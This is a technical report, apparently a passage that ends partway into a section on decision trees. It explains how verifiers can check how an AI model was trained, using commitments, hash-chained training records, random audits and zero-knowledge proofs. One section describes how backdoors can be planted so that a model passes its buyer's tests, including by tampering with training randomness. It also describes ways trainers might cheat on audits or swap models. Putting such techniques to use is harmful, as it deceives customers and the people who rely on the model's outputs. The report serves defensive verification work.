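# Proving how an AI model was trained and holding organisations to what they say when they share it

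## What one organisation needs to know about a model trained by another

Verifiable training is a group of techniques that let one organisation check how another trained an AI model. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and training is the long computation that sets them. The weights contain no readable record of that computation, so whoever receives them normally has to rely on what the trainer, the organisation that ran the training, says about the data, code and computing power used. Verifiable training gives stronger evidence to the verifier, meaning the customer, partner, auditor or agency that checks those claims. It draws on cryptography, security features inside chips, and the old auditing practice of checking a random sample.

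Research on proving how large models were trained is recent. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any protocol by which a trainer convinces a verifier of the data used to train a set of weights. Related, much older techniques based on digital signatures hold organisations to what they have said, whether or not it was true.

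### Four organisations and one model

A hypothetical company is building a model that reads hospital admission notes and warns of outbreaks. It trains the model partly on patient records from a health agency. The company owns no large cluster of GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic, so a cloud provider runs the training. An emergency agency will receive the finished weights and move staff and medicine based on the model's warnings.

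Each of the four could make a false claim. The cloud provider bills for a full run and saves money if it secretly does less. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, a protocol for checking outsourced training, tested such shortcuts: dropping part of the data at each step, reusing out-of-date results, and computing at lower precision than agreed.

The company has more ways to cheat. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a proposal for proving how a trainer adapted a language model, a cheating trainer might slip in data that the agreed policy forbids, skip or reorder updates, change the settings, or exceed a quota on some class of data. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, point out that competitive pressure also gives developers reason to under-report how much training went into a model and how many unplanned changes it took to get a working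 product. They also describe a swap after the audit, in which an auditor certifies one model and the company puts another into service. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, note that a company whose customers reach its model only over the internet has a commercial motive for that swap, since the substitute may be cheaper to run.

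The agencies can also misstate what happened. The health agency might hand over an outdated extract of its records and later insist that it sent the corrected one. The emergency agency might damage the model with its own adjustments and blame the company, and the company might reply that it never sent that version.

Who counts as the trainer depends on who is checking. The company has to check the cloud provider, and the two agencies have to check the company, which can vouch for the training run only to the extent that the cloud provider's evidence supports it.

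### Proof, attribution and secrecy

The emergency agency needs proof that the stated code ran on the stated data for the stated number of steps and produced these weights. It also needs proof of who made each statement, strong enough to convince a court or an inspector even if the speaker later denies making it. Cryptographers call this non-repudiation. The health agency and the company need to control what everyone else sees, because patient records are confidential and the company sells its training method.

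A method can provide one of these without the others. A signed statement can be false, and although the signature lets a court hold the signer responsible, it doesn't show what the GPUs computed. A valid proof that a training run used a certain dataset may not show who supplied the dataset. Publishing everything would help prove what happened in the run but would destroy secrecy. Each need therefore has its own tools: signatures and public logs for attribution, partial disclosure of records for secrecy, and, for the run itself, a larger set of techniques that starts with the ideas below.

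No tool can guarantee that the data itself is correct. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, separate computational integrity (the stated program really ran on the stated input) from data integrity (the input really came from the stated source), and they warn that neither ensures correctness. A system can confirm that a weather report came from a given website without confirming that it rained. In the outbreak case, the evidence can tie the patient records to the health agency, but the proof will still succeed if a hospital coded influenza as pneumonia.

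### Why tests of the finished model fall short

The easiest check is to try the model out. The emergency agency could run it on last winter's admissions and count how many outbreaks it detected. This test measures performance on ordinary cases, which is most of what matters to many buyers, but it reveals little about how the company trained the model.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a model can pass its buyer's tests and still contain a backdoor. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on applications it held back, and the accuracy is as promised. But the firm has built the model so that a slight change to any application, say in the last digits of the amount requested, turns a refusal into an approval. The firm can sell that trick to applicants.

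Goldwasser and colleagues gave two ways to plant a backdoor in a model. The first uses digital signatures to add one to any existing model. A tester who can only query the model cannot feasibly find even one input on which the clean and altered versions disagree, and a few rounds of further training by the buyer may not remove the backdoor. In the second, the firm runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the algorithm draws at the start. Even a buyer who has the weights and the training data cannot tell that the model was altered, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. This stronger result was proved for two simple families of model, not for large language models. It still matters for the rest of this report because it shows that a verifier who checks the code and data but not the random numbers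 can miss a backdoor.

Su and colleagues built an attack on the training process that, in experiments, changed a model's answers on chosen targets but hardly moved its overall benchmark scores.

Retraining the model from scratch to compare the weights takes as much compute as the original run, and Aguirre and Millet note that identical code and data can still produce different weights. The verifier therefore has to check individual steps of the training process.

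### One step of training

Training repeats the same steps many times. The computer takes a small set of examples, called a batch, from the data. In the forward pass, it runs the model on the batch to get predictions. A formula called the loss turns the errors in those predictions into one number. The computer then calculates the gradient, which gives, for each weight, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed. Finally, the optimiser, a fixed rule for using the gradient, adjusts the weights in a way that should lower the loss.

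A model that predicts *w* × *x*, with a single weight *w* set to 3, shows the whole routine. The batch holds one example, with *x* = 2 and the right answer 10. The forward pass gives 6, so the squared-error loss is (6 − 10)² = 16. The gradient is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16, so raising *w* lowers the loss. An optimiser that subtracts 0.01 times the gradient moves *w* to 3.16. The prediction becomes 6.32 and the loss drops to about 13.5.

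Real optimisers also keep running averages of past gradients, and these make up the optimiser state. A step is then a function of three inputs, which is how Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, a system for certifying training runs, treat it:

(*w*ₜ₊₁, *s*ₜ₊₁) = Step(*w*ₜ, *s*ₜ, *b*ₜ)

Here *w* stands for the weights, *s* for the optimiser state and *b* for the batch. Anyone with these three inputs and the code can compute the outputs. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) extends this to whole runs, arguing that the weights at any moment are the nearly deterministic result of the settings, the random seed and the order of the data. A false history would have to contain at least one step whose outputs do not follow from its inputs.

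### Hashes, commitments, Merkle trees and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, gives 256 bits, or 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one bit gives an unrelated hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

That is nearly enough to build a commitment, a short value that fixes a secret without revealing it. According to Balan and colleagues, a commitment must be hiding, meaning that the value reveals nothing about the secret, and binding, meaning that its maker cannot later reveal a different secret that matches it. A hash alone is binding but may not be hiding, because if the company publishes the hash of its learning rate (the 0.01 in the example above), a rival can hash every plausible learning rate until one matches. The usual remedy is to hash the secret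 together with a long random string. To open the commitment, the company reveals both, and anyone can recompute the hash to check it.

The company may want to reveal one record from a dataset of millions without revealing the rest, which it can do with a Merkle tree. The company hashes each record, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and so on until one hash remains, the Merkle root. To show that a record belongs to the dataset, the company reveals the record and the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier recomputes the path up to the root. The path has 20 hashes for a million records and 30 for a billion.

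A digital signature lets the verifier check who produced a hash or Merkle root, which can't be determined from the hash or root alone. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature on a message, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. The usual security requirement is that even someone who has collected many signed messages should be unable to produce a valid signature on a new one. If the company signs a Merkle root, its signature covers every record under that root.

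### What a proof promises

Once the verifier has a commitment, it can demand a proof of a statement about the secret inside. Three properties describe how good such a proof is. Completeness means an honest prover with a true statement convinces the verifier. Soundness means a prover with a false statement fails to do so, except with a small probability that the designers state. Zero knowledge means the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

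A standard illustration uses two balls, one red and one green, and a colour-blind friend who doubts that they differ. The friend holds them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. A person who sees the colours is right every time (completeness). Someone bluffing about two identical balls is right half the time, and has about a one-in-a-million chance of answering correctly for twenty rounds in a row (soundness). The friend becomes convinced that the balls differ without learning which one is red.

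Proofs about training use arithmetic over millions of numbers instead of balls. Many systems handle this arithmetic with a protocol called sumcheck, which reduces a claim about an enormous sum to a claim about one random point. Some systems offer only the other two properties, without zero knowledge. Liu and Sharma state both for a record of a training run. If every recorded step is correct, the verifier accepts with probability 1. If at least a given number of steps are false, the verifier accepts with a probability below a bound that depends on that number, so the guarantee is weaker when fewer steps are false.

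### Why an honest rerun can give different numbers

Completeness is harder to achieve for training than it sounds. If the verifier repeats a step with the same inputs and code on another machine, the result will often differ slightly even if nobody cheated.

Computers store most numbers used in training in floating-point form, with a fixed count of significant digits, and round after each operation. The order in which they add numbers can therefore change the result. For example, the format bfloat16, which is common in AI, keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can hold only even numbers. If a computer adds 256, 1 and 1 from left to right, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, and adding the last 1 gives 256 again. If it adds the two ones first, the sum is 256 + 2 = 258, which fits exactly.

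Formats with more digits behave the same way at a finer scale. A GPU splits each long sum among many parallel threads, and the order in which it combines the partial sums can depend on the chip model, the software and even the timing of that run. Each difference is tiny, but two honest runs that differ only in the last digit of one weight have unrelated hashes, so a verifier who compares hashes will accuse an honest trainer.

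There are three broad ways to deal with this. The trainer can force every sum into a fixed order, which slows the computation somewhat. The verifier can compare the numbers themselves and tolerate small differences, as Su and colleagues do. They measured their tolerance on honest runs across ten kinds of GPU, and reported that it rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest checks when the training configuration stayed the same. Or both sides can switch to fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as scaled integers and makes addition exact. Most zero-knowledge systems need fixed-point numbers anyway, but they then prove a slightly different computation from the one the GPU would normally do.

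### The training record

A training record is the chain of commitments that a run leaves behind. It begins before the first step. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, would have the trainer publish one hash that covers three things:

*r*₀ = H( H(specification) ‖ root(dataset) ‖ root(*w*₀) )

H is the hash function, ‖ joins strings end to end, and *w*₀ is the initial weights. The specification describes one complete training step, including the structure of the model, the number formats, the batch size and the random seeds. A seed is a short number from which the computer derives all the "random" choices of a run, such as the order in which it reads the data. Fixing the dataset and the seed therefore also fixes which patient records belong in the batch at step 40,000, so the company cannot drop awkward ones later.

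Committing to the seed is still not quite enough because, as the backdoor result shows, a dishonest trainer could pick a harmful starting point and commit to that. Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies: the verifier supplies the randomness, the trainer proves that it drew the numbers properly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, generate the numbers together. In a simple version, the company commits to one random number, the emergency agency then announces another, and the seed is a hash of the two, so neither side can steer the result. The company could still abandon runs whose seed it dislikes and start again, so there has to be a public record of every start.

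After that the record grows by one link per step. Let *c*ₜ be a commitment to the weights and optimiser state after step *t*. The new link is

*r*ₜ = H( *r*ₜ₋₁ ‖ *c*ₜ ‖ *t* )

Each link contains the one before, so a change to step 500 alters every link from 500 onwards. Once the company has published or signed the latest link, it can no longer change earlier steps unnoticed. The state at the end of one step is also the state at the start of the next. Su and colleagues enforce this with a commitment to a single ordered list of states, so that a trainer cannot show a checker one version as the end of a stretch and another as the start of the next. They also tie the two ends of the list to the agreed initial model and the delivered model, so the trainer cannot simply substitute a different model at either end.

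The links are much smaller than what they commit to. For a model with 405 billion weights, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put one snapshot of the weights at about 810 gigabytes, while a SHA-256 link takes 32 bytes. The record of a million steps would fit in 32 megabytes. The trainer's main burden is keeping, or being able to regenerate, the snapshots that a verifier may ask to see.

Designs differ over who may see the contents. *OVIG* assumes that the checkers can see the initial model, the dataset and the training rules, and it offers no privacy for the data in a dispute. As it stands, it would therefore be ruled out for the health agency's records. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues keep the specification private and show the verifier only its hash.

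The record proves very little on its own, because a company could fill it with hashes of invented numbers and the chain would still look normal. It becomes evidence only when someone examines the data behind a hash and checks that the step it records follows from the previous one.

### Commit first, challenge afterwards

Checking every step would mean repeating the whole run, so a verifier usually checks a few. The check is only useful if the verifier chooses those steps after the record is final. If the company knows in advance that the emergency agency will look at steps 17, 402 and 90,311, it can do those three properly and make up the rest.

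The verifier must also be unable to manipulate the choice of steps, since an agency that could pick them freely might use audits to look for trade secrets. To address both concerns, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have the verifier pick a secret audit seed before training and publish a commitment to it. The trainer then runs the job and publishes its links. The verifier signs the last link, which freezes the record, and only then reveals the seed, from which both sides compute the list of steps to check.

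Su and colleagues select which stretches of training to audit without relying on a secret held by the verifier. They hash the trainer's final commitments together with a public random value generated only after the trainer has posted them. Without this value, the trainer could keep changing some harmless detail of its record until the hash selected only steps it had run honestly.

With either method, if the trainer cannot produce the data behind a selected step, the verifier must count that as a failure and not select another step in its place. Otherwise the trainer could excuse any false step by claiming that a disk crash had destroyed the data.

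### How many steps to check

Suppose a fraction *f* of the steps is false and the verifier picks a step at random. The check misses with probability 1 − *f*. If the verifier makes *k* independent picks, all of them miss with probability (1 − *f*)ᵏ, so the chance of catching at least one false step is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

With *f* = 1% and *k* = 300, the chance that every check misses is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so the verifier catches the cheat about 95% of the time. With 1,000 checks, the chance of a miss falls to roughly 4 in 100,000, the figure Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use.

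| Share of steps that are false | 300 checks | 1,000 checks | 10,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 99.996% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 63% | 99.995% |
| One in a million | 0.03% | 0.1% | 1% |

The number of checks needed to catch a given fraction of skipped steps does not depend on the length of the run. The same arithmetic has long been used to check files in remote storage. *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, by Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, shows that 460 random checks detect corruption in 1% of a file's blocks with more than 99% probability, whatever the size of the file. Random checks suit the company's dispute with the cloud provider well, because a provider that skips 1% of the steps saves about 1% of the cost and has a 95% chance of being caught by 300 checks.

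The formula assumes that a check always detects a false step. If a check detects one only with probability *q*, the formula should use *f* × *q* instead of *f*. *q* can fall below 1 when the comparison allows for rounding, and a careful cheat will falsify the steps where it does.

The bottom row of the table shows the main weakness. Someone who wants to plant a behaviour, rather than save money, may need very few false steps. In principle one is enough. The company could replace the weights at step 600,000 with others it prepared elsewhere, then train honestly to the end. In a run of a million steps, 300 checks would find that false step about 0.03% of the time. Checking a fixed share of the run helps only a little. Liu and Sharma check about 1% of updates, which by the formula gives a 1% chance of catching a single false step, a 63% chance of catching at least one of a hundred, and a 95%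 chance of catching at least one of three hundred.

Ateniese and colleagues protect stored files against small corruptions by adding redundant data with an error-correcting code. A little damage can then be repaired, so an attacker has to do a lot of visible damage to cause any harm. Training has no equivalent protection, because every later step builds on the altered weights and nothing restores the correct ones. To catch a single false step in a run of a million with 95% probability by sampling alone, the verifier would have to check 950,000 steps. An agency that fears an attack on a single step needs evidence that covers every step.

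## Zero-knowledge proofs of the training steps

A zero-knowledge proof of training covers every step of a run, so it can expose a single false step that random checks would almost certainly miss. The verifier sees neither the data nor the weights. But in the cases researchers have measured, producing the proof took hundreds or thousands of times as long as the training.

### The statement that the trainer proves

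Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, gave the idea its formal definition. The trainer proves that it holds a model *M* and a dataset *D* that match two published commitments, and that a stated training algorithm *A* produces *M* from *D*. With the random seed written out, the statement is

*m* = Com(*M*, *r*₁),  *d* = Com(*D*, *r*₂),  *M* = *A*(*D*, seed)

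Here *m* and *d* are the commitments, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the random strings that keep them from revealing their contents. The verifier holds *m*, *d*, the seed and a description of *A*, which gives the model's structure, the number of steps, the batch size and the learning rate. In the outbreak case, the emergency agency would learn that the weights behind *m* came from the patient records behind *d* without seeing the weights or the records. Further proofs can use the same commitments. For example, Garg and colleagues suggest proving that a particular answer came from the model behind *m*, or that the dataset behind *d* contains certain records.

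Balan and colleagues point out that proofs of training do not hide the training procedure, because the verifier needs it to check the proof. A company that treats its settings as a trade secret would have to reveal them or use a more elaborate proof.

### From training code to equations

The trainer first converts every number to fixed point, because most of these proof systems work in a finite field. The field here is the whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1, where *p* is a large prime and results wrap round to 0 at *p*.

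The one-weight model from earlier shows how this works. With a scale of 100, the weight 3 becomes 300, the input 2 becomes 200 and the right answer 10 becomes 1,000. The forward pass multiplies 300 by 200 to get 60,000. This includes the scale twice, so the trainer divides by 100 to get 600, the fixed-point form of 6. The error is 600 − 1,000 = −400, which in the field is *p* − 400. The gradient is −1,600, the learning rate of 0.01 becomes 1, and the new weight is 316, or 3.16 as before. A learning rate of 0.001 would have rounded to zero and left the weight unchanged, so real systems need a much finer scale.

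Each operation then becomes an equation, or constraint. The multiplication and rounding in the forward pass become

*w* × *x* = 100 × *y* + *e*,  with *e* between 0 and 99

where *y* is the prediction and *e* the remainder that rounding drops. The backward pass and the weight update turn into equations of the same kind. Cryptographers call the full list of secret values that satisfy all the equations the witness. For training, it includes the data, the weights, every intermediate result and every gradient.

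A missing constraint can let a false result pass verification. If the equations limit *e* but not *y*, a cheating trainer could set *e* to 1, which leaves 59,999 to divide by 100. The division has no exact answer in ordinary whole numbers, but it has one in a finite field, typically an enormous number unrelated to the true prediction of 600. The equation holds, so the verifier accepts. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, a system for proving the training of decision trees, report that earlier proofs of training and inference had gaps that let a cheating provider deviate from the correct computation. They warn that wrap-around endangers machine-learning proofs generally, and they add range checks throughout. A verifier therefore has to trust the list of equations, or have someone audit it, as well as trusting the cryptography.

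Once the equations exist, the rest follows a standard pattern of three algorithms, described in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The first, key generation, turns the equations into a proving key and a verification key. The trainer runs the second on the proving key and the witness to produce the proof. The verifier runs the third, which needs only the verification key, the public values and the proof. A trainer can also use a zkVM, a virtual machine that outputs a proof that a program ran correctly, to avoid writing equations by hand for each model. *Computational Attestations of Polynomial Integrity Towards Verifiable Back-Propagation* (Ray and El Jazmi, 2025) used a zkVM to prove the backward pass with fixed-point numbers.

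The change of number system slows training even before any proving starts. Garg and colleagues trained a small model in about 1 second with ordinary floating-point numbers and in about 11.5 seconds in the 128-bit field that their proof required. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), which measured where proving time goes in six systems, reports that the mismatch is worse on GPUs. Manufacturers design the fastest GPU circuits for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while field elements in many provers have about 256 bits.

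### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

Neural networks spend most of their arithmetic on matrix products. Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, found in the 1970s that checking such a product is much easier than computing it. Take

*A* = [[1, 2], [3, 4]],  *B* = [[5, 6], [7, 8]],  *C* = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

and suppose the trainer claims that *A* × *B* = *C*. The verifier picks a random vector, say *r* = (1, 2), and multiplies both sides by it. On the left it computes *B* × *r* first, which gives (5 + 12, 7 + 16) = (17, 23), and then multiplies by *A* to get (17 + 46, 51 + 92) = (63, 143). On the right, *C* × *r* is (19 + 44, 43 + 100) = (63, 143). The two sides agree.

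If the trainer had put 51 in place of 50, the right-hand side would have been (63, 145) and the verifier would have rejected the claim. But the trainer must not know *r* before fixing *C*. Otherwise, the trainer could replace the bottom row of *C* with (45, 49), which also gives 45 + 98 = 143 because the two errors cancel. If the verifier picks *r* at random from a field of size *p* after the trainer has fixed *C*, the errors cancel with probability at most 1 in *p*.

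Freivalds' test saves more computation as the matrices get larger. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices by the schoolbook method takes about 69 billion multiplications. Checking the result with Freivalds' test takes three matrix-vector products, or about 50 million multiplications.

The test still requires the verifier to read all three matrices, so it offers no secrecy, and the work adds up over a long training run. Proofs of training keep the test's main idea, a random combination that the trainer cannot predict, but apply it to data hidden behind commitments.

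### Sumcheck, round by round

Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of row entries times the matching column entries, so the trainer can use sumcheck to prove that the product is correct.

Take a row (1, 2, 3, 4) and a column (5, 6, 7, 8). The trainer claims that the sum of products, 5 + 12 + 21 + 32, is 70. Number the four positions in binary as 00, 01, 10 and 11, and call the two digits *x* and *y*. The formula 1 + 2*x* + *y* then gives the four row entries, and 5 + 2*x* + *y* gives the column entries. Both formulas also have values when *x* and *y* are numbers other than 0 and 1, and the protocol depends on that. The quantity to sum is

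*f*(*x*, *y*) = (1 + 2*x* + *y*)(5 + 2*x* + *y*)

*Round 1.* The trainer adds up *f* over both values of *y*, keeps *x* as a variable, and sends the result, *g*(*x*) = 17 + 28*x* + 8*x*². The verifier checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 17 + 53 = 70, as claimed. It then picks a random number, say 3, and computes *g*(3) = 173. The trainer now has to show that *f*(3, 0) + *f*(3, 1) = 173.

In round 2, the trainer sends *h*(*y*) = *f*(3, *y*) = 77 + 18*y* + *y*². The verifier checks that *h*(0) + *h*(1) = 77 + 96 = 173, picks another random number, say 2, and computes *h*(2) = 117.

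For the final check, the verifier needs the true value of *f*(3, 2). The row formula gives 1 + 6 + 2 = 9 at that point and the column formula gives 5 + 6 + 2 = 13. Their product is 117, so the verifier accepts.

If the trainer had claimed 71, it would have had to send a false *g* whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 71, such as 17 + 29*x* + 8*x*². At *x* = 3 this gives 176, while the true value is 173, so the trainer enters the next round with another false claim. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so the trainer can avoid detection only if the random number in some round is one of those points. Otherwise the final check exposes the false claim.

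Checking a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds because each round halves the number of terms left. In each round, the verifier reads one short formula, while the trainer has to go through all the remaining terms. The chance that the verifier accepts a false sum is at most 60/*p*, which is negligible when *p* has 254 bits.

To check a whole matrix product, the verifier picks random weights for the rows and columns, much as in Freivalds' test. The weights combine all the entries into a single sum, and the prover and verifier then run the sumcheck protocol on it.

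In the example, the verifier worked out 9 and 13 from the row and column, but in a real proof the row and column are secret. The trainer commits to them beforehand with a polynomial commitment, which lets it later reveal the formula's value at one point, such as (3, 2), and prove that the value matches the commitment. Plain sumcheck messages also leak information about the data, so zero-knowledge versions hide the messages. The two sides don't need to exchange messages if the trainer can generate the random challenges itself. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a system for fine-tuning language models, derives each challenge by hashing everything the trainer has committed to so far. The result is a file that anyone can check later.

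### Lookup tables for ReLU and softmax

Sumcheck handles additions and multiplications, but neural networks also use functions that are hard to express in those terms. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

A lookup argument handles functions such as ReLU with a public table that lists every permitted input with its output. The trainer proves that each input-output pair it used is in the table, without revealing which pairs it used. For ReLU on the integers from −2 to 2, the table has five rows: −2→0, −1→0, 0→0, 1→1 and 2→2. Multiplying the output by a random number and adding the input turns each pair into a single number. If the random number is 10, the rows become −2, −1, 0, 11 and 22.

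Suppose the trainer used ReLU three times, once on −1 and twice on 2. Its secret list is −1, 22, 22, and it commits to a count of how often it used each row. The verifier then picks a random *X*, and the trainer proves that

1/(*X* − 1) + 1/(*X* + 22) + 1/(*X* + 22) = 1/(*X* − 1) + 2/(*X* + 22)

The left side comes from the secret list, and the right side from the table and the counts. If the trainer had claimed that ReLU turns −1 into 1, the list would contain −1 + 10 = 9 and the left side would include 1/(*X* + 9). No row of the table produces that term, so the two sides would differ for almost every *X*. Since both sides are sums, sumcheck can verify them.

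Softmax needs another trick, because a table with a row for every possible score would be too large. Liao and colleagues split each exponent into digits, look up the power of *e* for each digit in a separate table, and multiply the results. For example, *e*^(−3.27) equals *e*^(−3) × *e*^(−0.2) × *e*^(−0.07), so three tables of ten rows can replace one table of a thousand. Their system uses five digits, each with a table of 65,536 rows. When Xia and colleagues later timed the system, lookups took 27% to 39% of the proving time.

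The trainer can also prove ReLU without a table. In *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023), the trainer also commits to the absolute value *h* of every input *z* and to a bit *s*, which is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. The trainer then proves three multiplications: *z* = *h* × (2*s* − 1), the output is *h* × *s*, and the gradient passed back is the incoming gradient times *s*. For *z* = −3, *h* is 3 and *s* is 0, so the output and the returned gradient are both zero.

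### One proof for many steps

A trainer can use these tools to prove one training step. A run of 10,000 steps would produce 10,000 proofs, and the verifier would have to check each one and confirm that every step starts where the previous one ended.

Recursive composition combines the proofs for individual training steps into one. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so the trainer can write the check as equations and prove that it did the check correctly. The proof for step *t* then shows that the trainer computed step *t* correctly from the previous state and that it holds a valid proof for that state. The earlier proof covers the step before it in the same way, and so on back to the initial weights. The verifier checks only the last proof, whose size stays the same regardless of the number of steps.

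Checking the previous proof adds computation at every step, because the trainer has to prove that check as well as the training itself. Researchers have put much of their effort into reducing this added computation.

### The systems of 2023 and 2024

In one of the earliest practical results, Garg and colleagues proved the training of a logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each input by one weight and adds up the results, on 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. The trainer needed about an hour for the data checks and just under nine minutes for the part that depends on the model, while the verifier needed about 27 seconds. Ordinary training took one second, so proving took about 4,200 times as long. The whole proof was less than 350 megabytes, under a tenth of the size of the dataset, though that figure includes an estimate for a preparatory phase that they did not time.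 The trainer can train another model on the same records without repeating the data checks.

Sun and colleagues moved on to neural networks with zkDL, which proved each update of an 8-layer network with over 10 million weights in less than a second, with 64 images per batch. It gets this speed by proving similar operations together. It stacks matrix products of the same shape, from different layers and training steps, and proves them in whatever order suits the hardware. Adding more products to the stack lengthens the sumcheck part of the proof only slightly.

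Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, built Kaizen, which combines sumcheck with recursive composition. They tested it on VGG-11, an image-recognition network, with 10 million weights and 16 images per batch. The preprint reports 22 minutes of proving per iteration, a 1.36-megabyte proof and a verification time of 103 milliseconds. The later conference version has different figures, which *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites as 882 seconds, 1.63 megabytes and 130 milliseconds. The survey *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) gives a similar proving time of 15 minutes, and reports that Kaizen is 24 times as fast as generic recursive proofs, compared with 43 times in the preprint.

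The proof takes only a tenth of a second to check, but a full training run has many iterations to prove. Proving 10,000 iterations would take about 153 days at 22 minutes each, or 102 days at 882 seconds each. With 16 images per batch, those iterations would cover a set of 50,000 images only a little over three times, and the network is tiny by current standards.

On the reported figures, zkDL is about a thousand times faster than Kaizen at the same number of weights. Part of that gap reflects a difference in work, because VGG-11 applies the same weights at many positions in an image, so its 10 million weights involve far more arithmetic than 10 million weights that each act once per image. With zkDL, the two sides must agree on the number of steps beforehand, and stacking more steps means holding more data at once. Kaizen lets the trainer continue for as long as it likes and produces one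 small proof of the whole history after every iteration, though this requires a recursive check. Speed alone is therefore not enough reason to choose zkDL for a run of unknown length that needs a compact certificate. Much of zkDL's speed also comes from code written for GPUs, while the gains reported for Kaizen come from its protocol.

### Systems since 2025

*SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) applies recursive proofs to recurrent networks, which read a text one character at a time and carry a memory from each character to the next. A proof has to follow that memory through the whole text and the gradients back along the same path. On a network with 12 million weights, the prover took 70.1 seconds per iteration and produced a 165-kilobyte proof that could be verified in 20 milliseconds. At that rate, 10,000 iterations would take about eight days. SUMMER would not necessarily prove VGG-11 faster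 than Kaizen, since the networks differ, but its speed makes proving a complete small training run feasible.

For large language models, researchers have mostly given up on proving all of training and turned to proving fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model to a task. A popular fine-tuning method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged. It trains two thin matrices and adds their product to one of the model's large weight matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million weights, two thin matrices of width 8 have only 65,536 weights in total.

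Liao and colleagues proved single LoRA steps on models with 3 billion to 13 billion weights, and published the system under a new name in *VeriLoRA* (2026). The proof covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the update. On one NVIDIA A100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, proving a step on a single example took 122 to 249 seconds, and the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. According to Xia and colleagues, proving a step takes about a thousand times as long as running it.

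LoRA suits these proofs because the large weights never change, so the trainer can commit to them once and reuse the commitment at every step. Xia and colleagues found that for a 7-billion-weight model, proving values from the fixed weights took about 11.5 seconds whether the input had 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) or 2,048. The same work for intermediate results took 6 seconds at 64 tokens and 55 seconds at 2,048. Memory was a harder limit. At 2,048 tokens, a step on a 13-billion-weight model did not fit in the memory of a 40-gigabyte card, and it took 327 seconds on an 80-gigabyte one.

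They also found that verification took 14% to 31% as long as proving. Liao and colleagues had reported about 1.5%, or 1.9 to 3.7 seconds. Taotao Wang is an author of both papers, so the higher figure did not come from a rival. An agency that planned its audits around the original numbers could run short of computing power.

If the outbreak company fine-tuned a language model for 1,000 steps with 16 admission notes per step, and proving time grew in proportion to the number of notes, proving the run would keep one such GPU busy for 23 to 46 days, not counting the time for commitments. More GPUs would shorten the wait. This much GPU time is expensive but conceivable for a model that directs emergency staff.

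*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports less time per LoRA step, 16.8 to 31.2 seconds on inputs of 2,048 tokens. Its method also combines the steps into one final proof of 4 to 6 megabytes, which takes less than 200 milliseconds to check. Xia and colleagues list the hardware as two to four 80-gigabyte GPUs and the model's size as not reported. Without that size, it is unclear whether the method is faster than VeriLoRA or the model was smaller.

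| System | Model | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, 1,024 features | About 70 minutes for the run | Under 350 MB | About 27 s |
| Kaizen, preprint by Abbaszadeh and colleagues | VGG-11, 10 million weights | 22 minutes per iteration | 1.36 MB | 103 ms |
| Kaizen, conference version as cited by Liang and colleagues | The same | 882 s per iteration | 1.63 MB | 130 ms |
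| SUMMER, by Li and Fan | Recurrent network, 12 million weights | 70.1 s per iteration | 165 kB | 20 ms |
| VeriLoRA, by Liao and colleagues | Language models, 3–13 billion weights, LoRA only | 122–249 s per example, plus commitments | 136–233 MB of commitments | 1.9–3.7 s |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Language model of unreported size, LoRA only | 16.8–31.2 s per step | 4–6 MB | Under 200 ms |

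Hospitals and agencies often work with tables of counts and test results, and for these the outbreak company might not use a neural network. XGBoost, a widely used program for such data, builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. Each branch splits the records using the question that best separates them, such as whether the patient's temperature was above 38.5 degrees.

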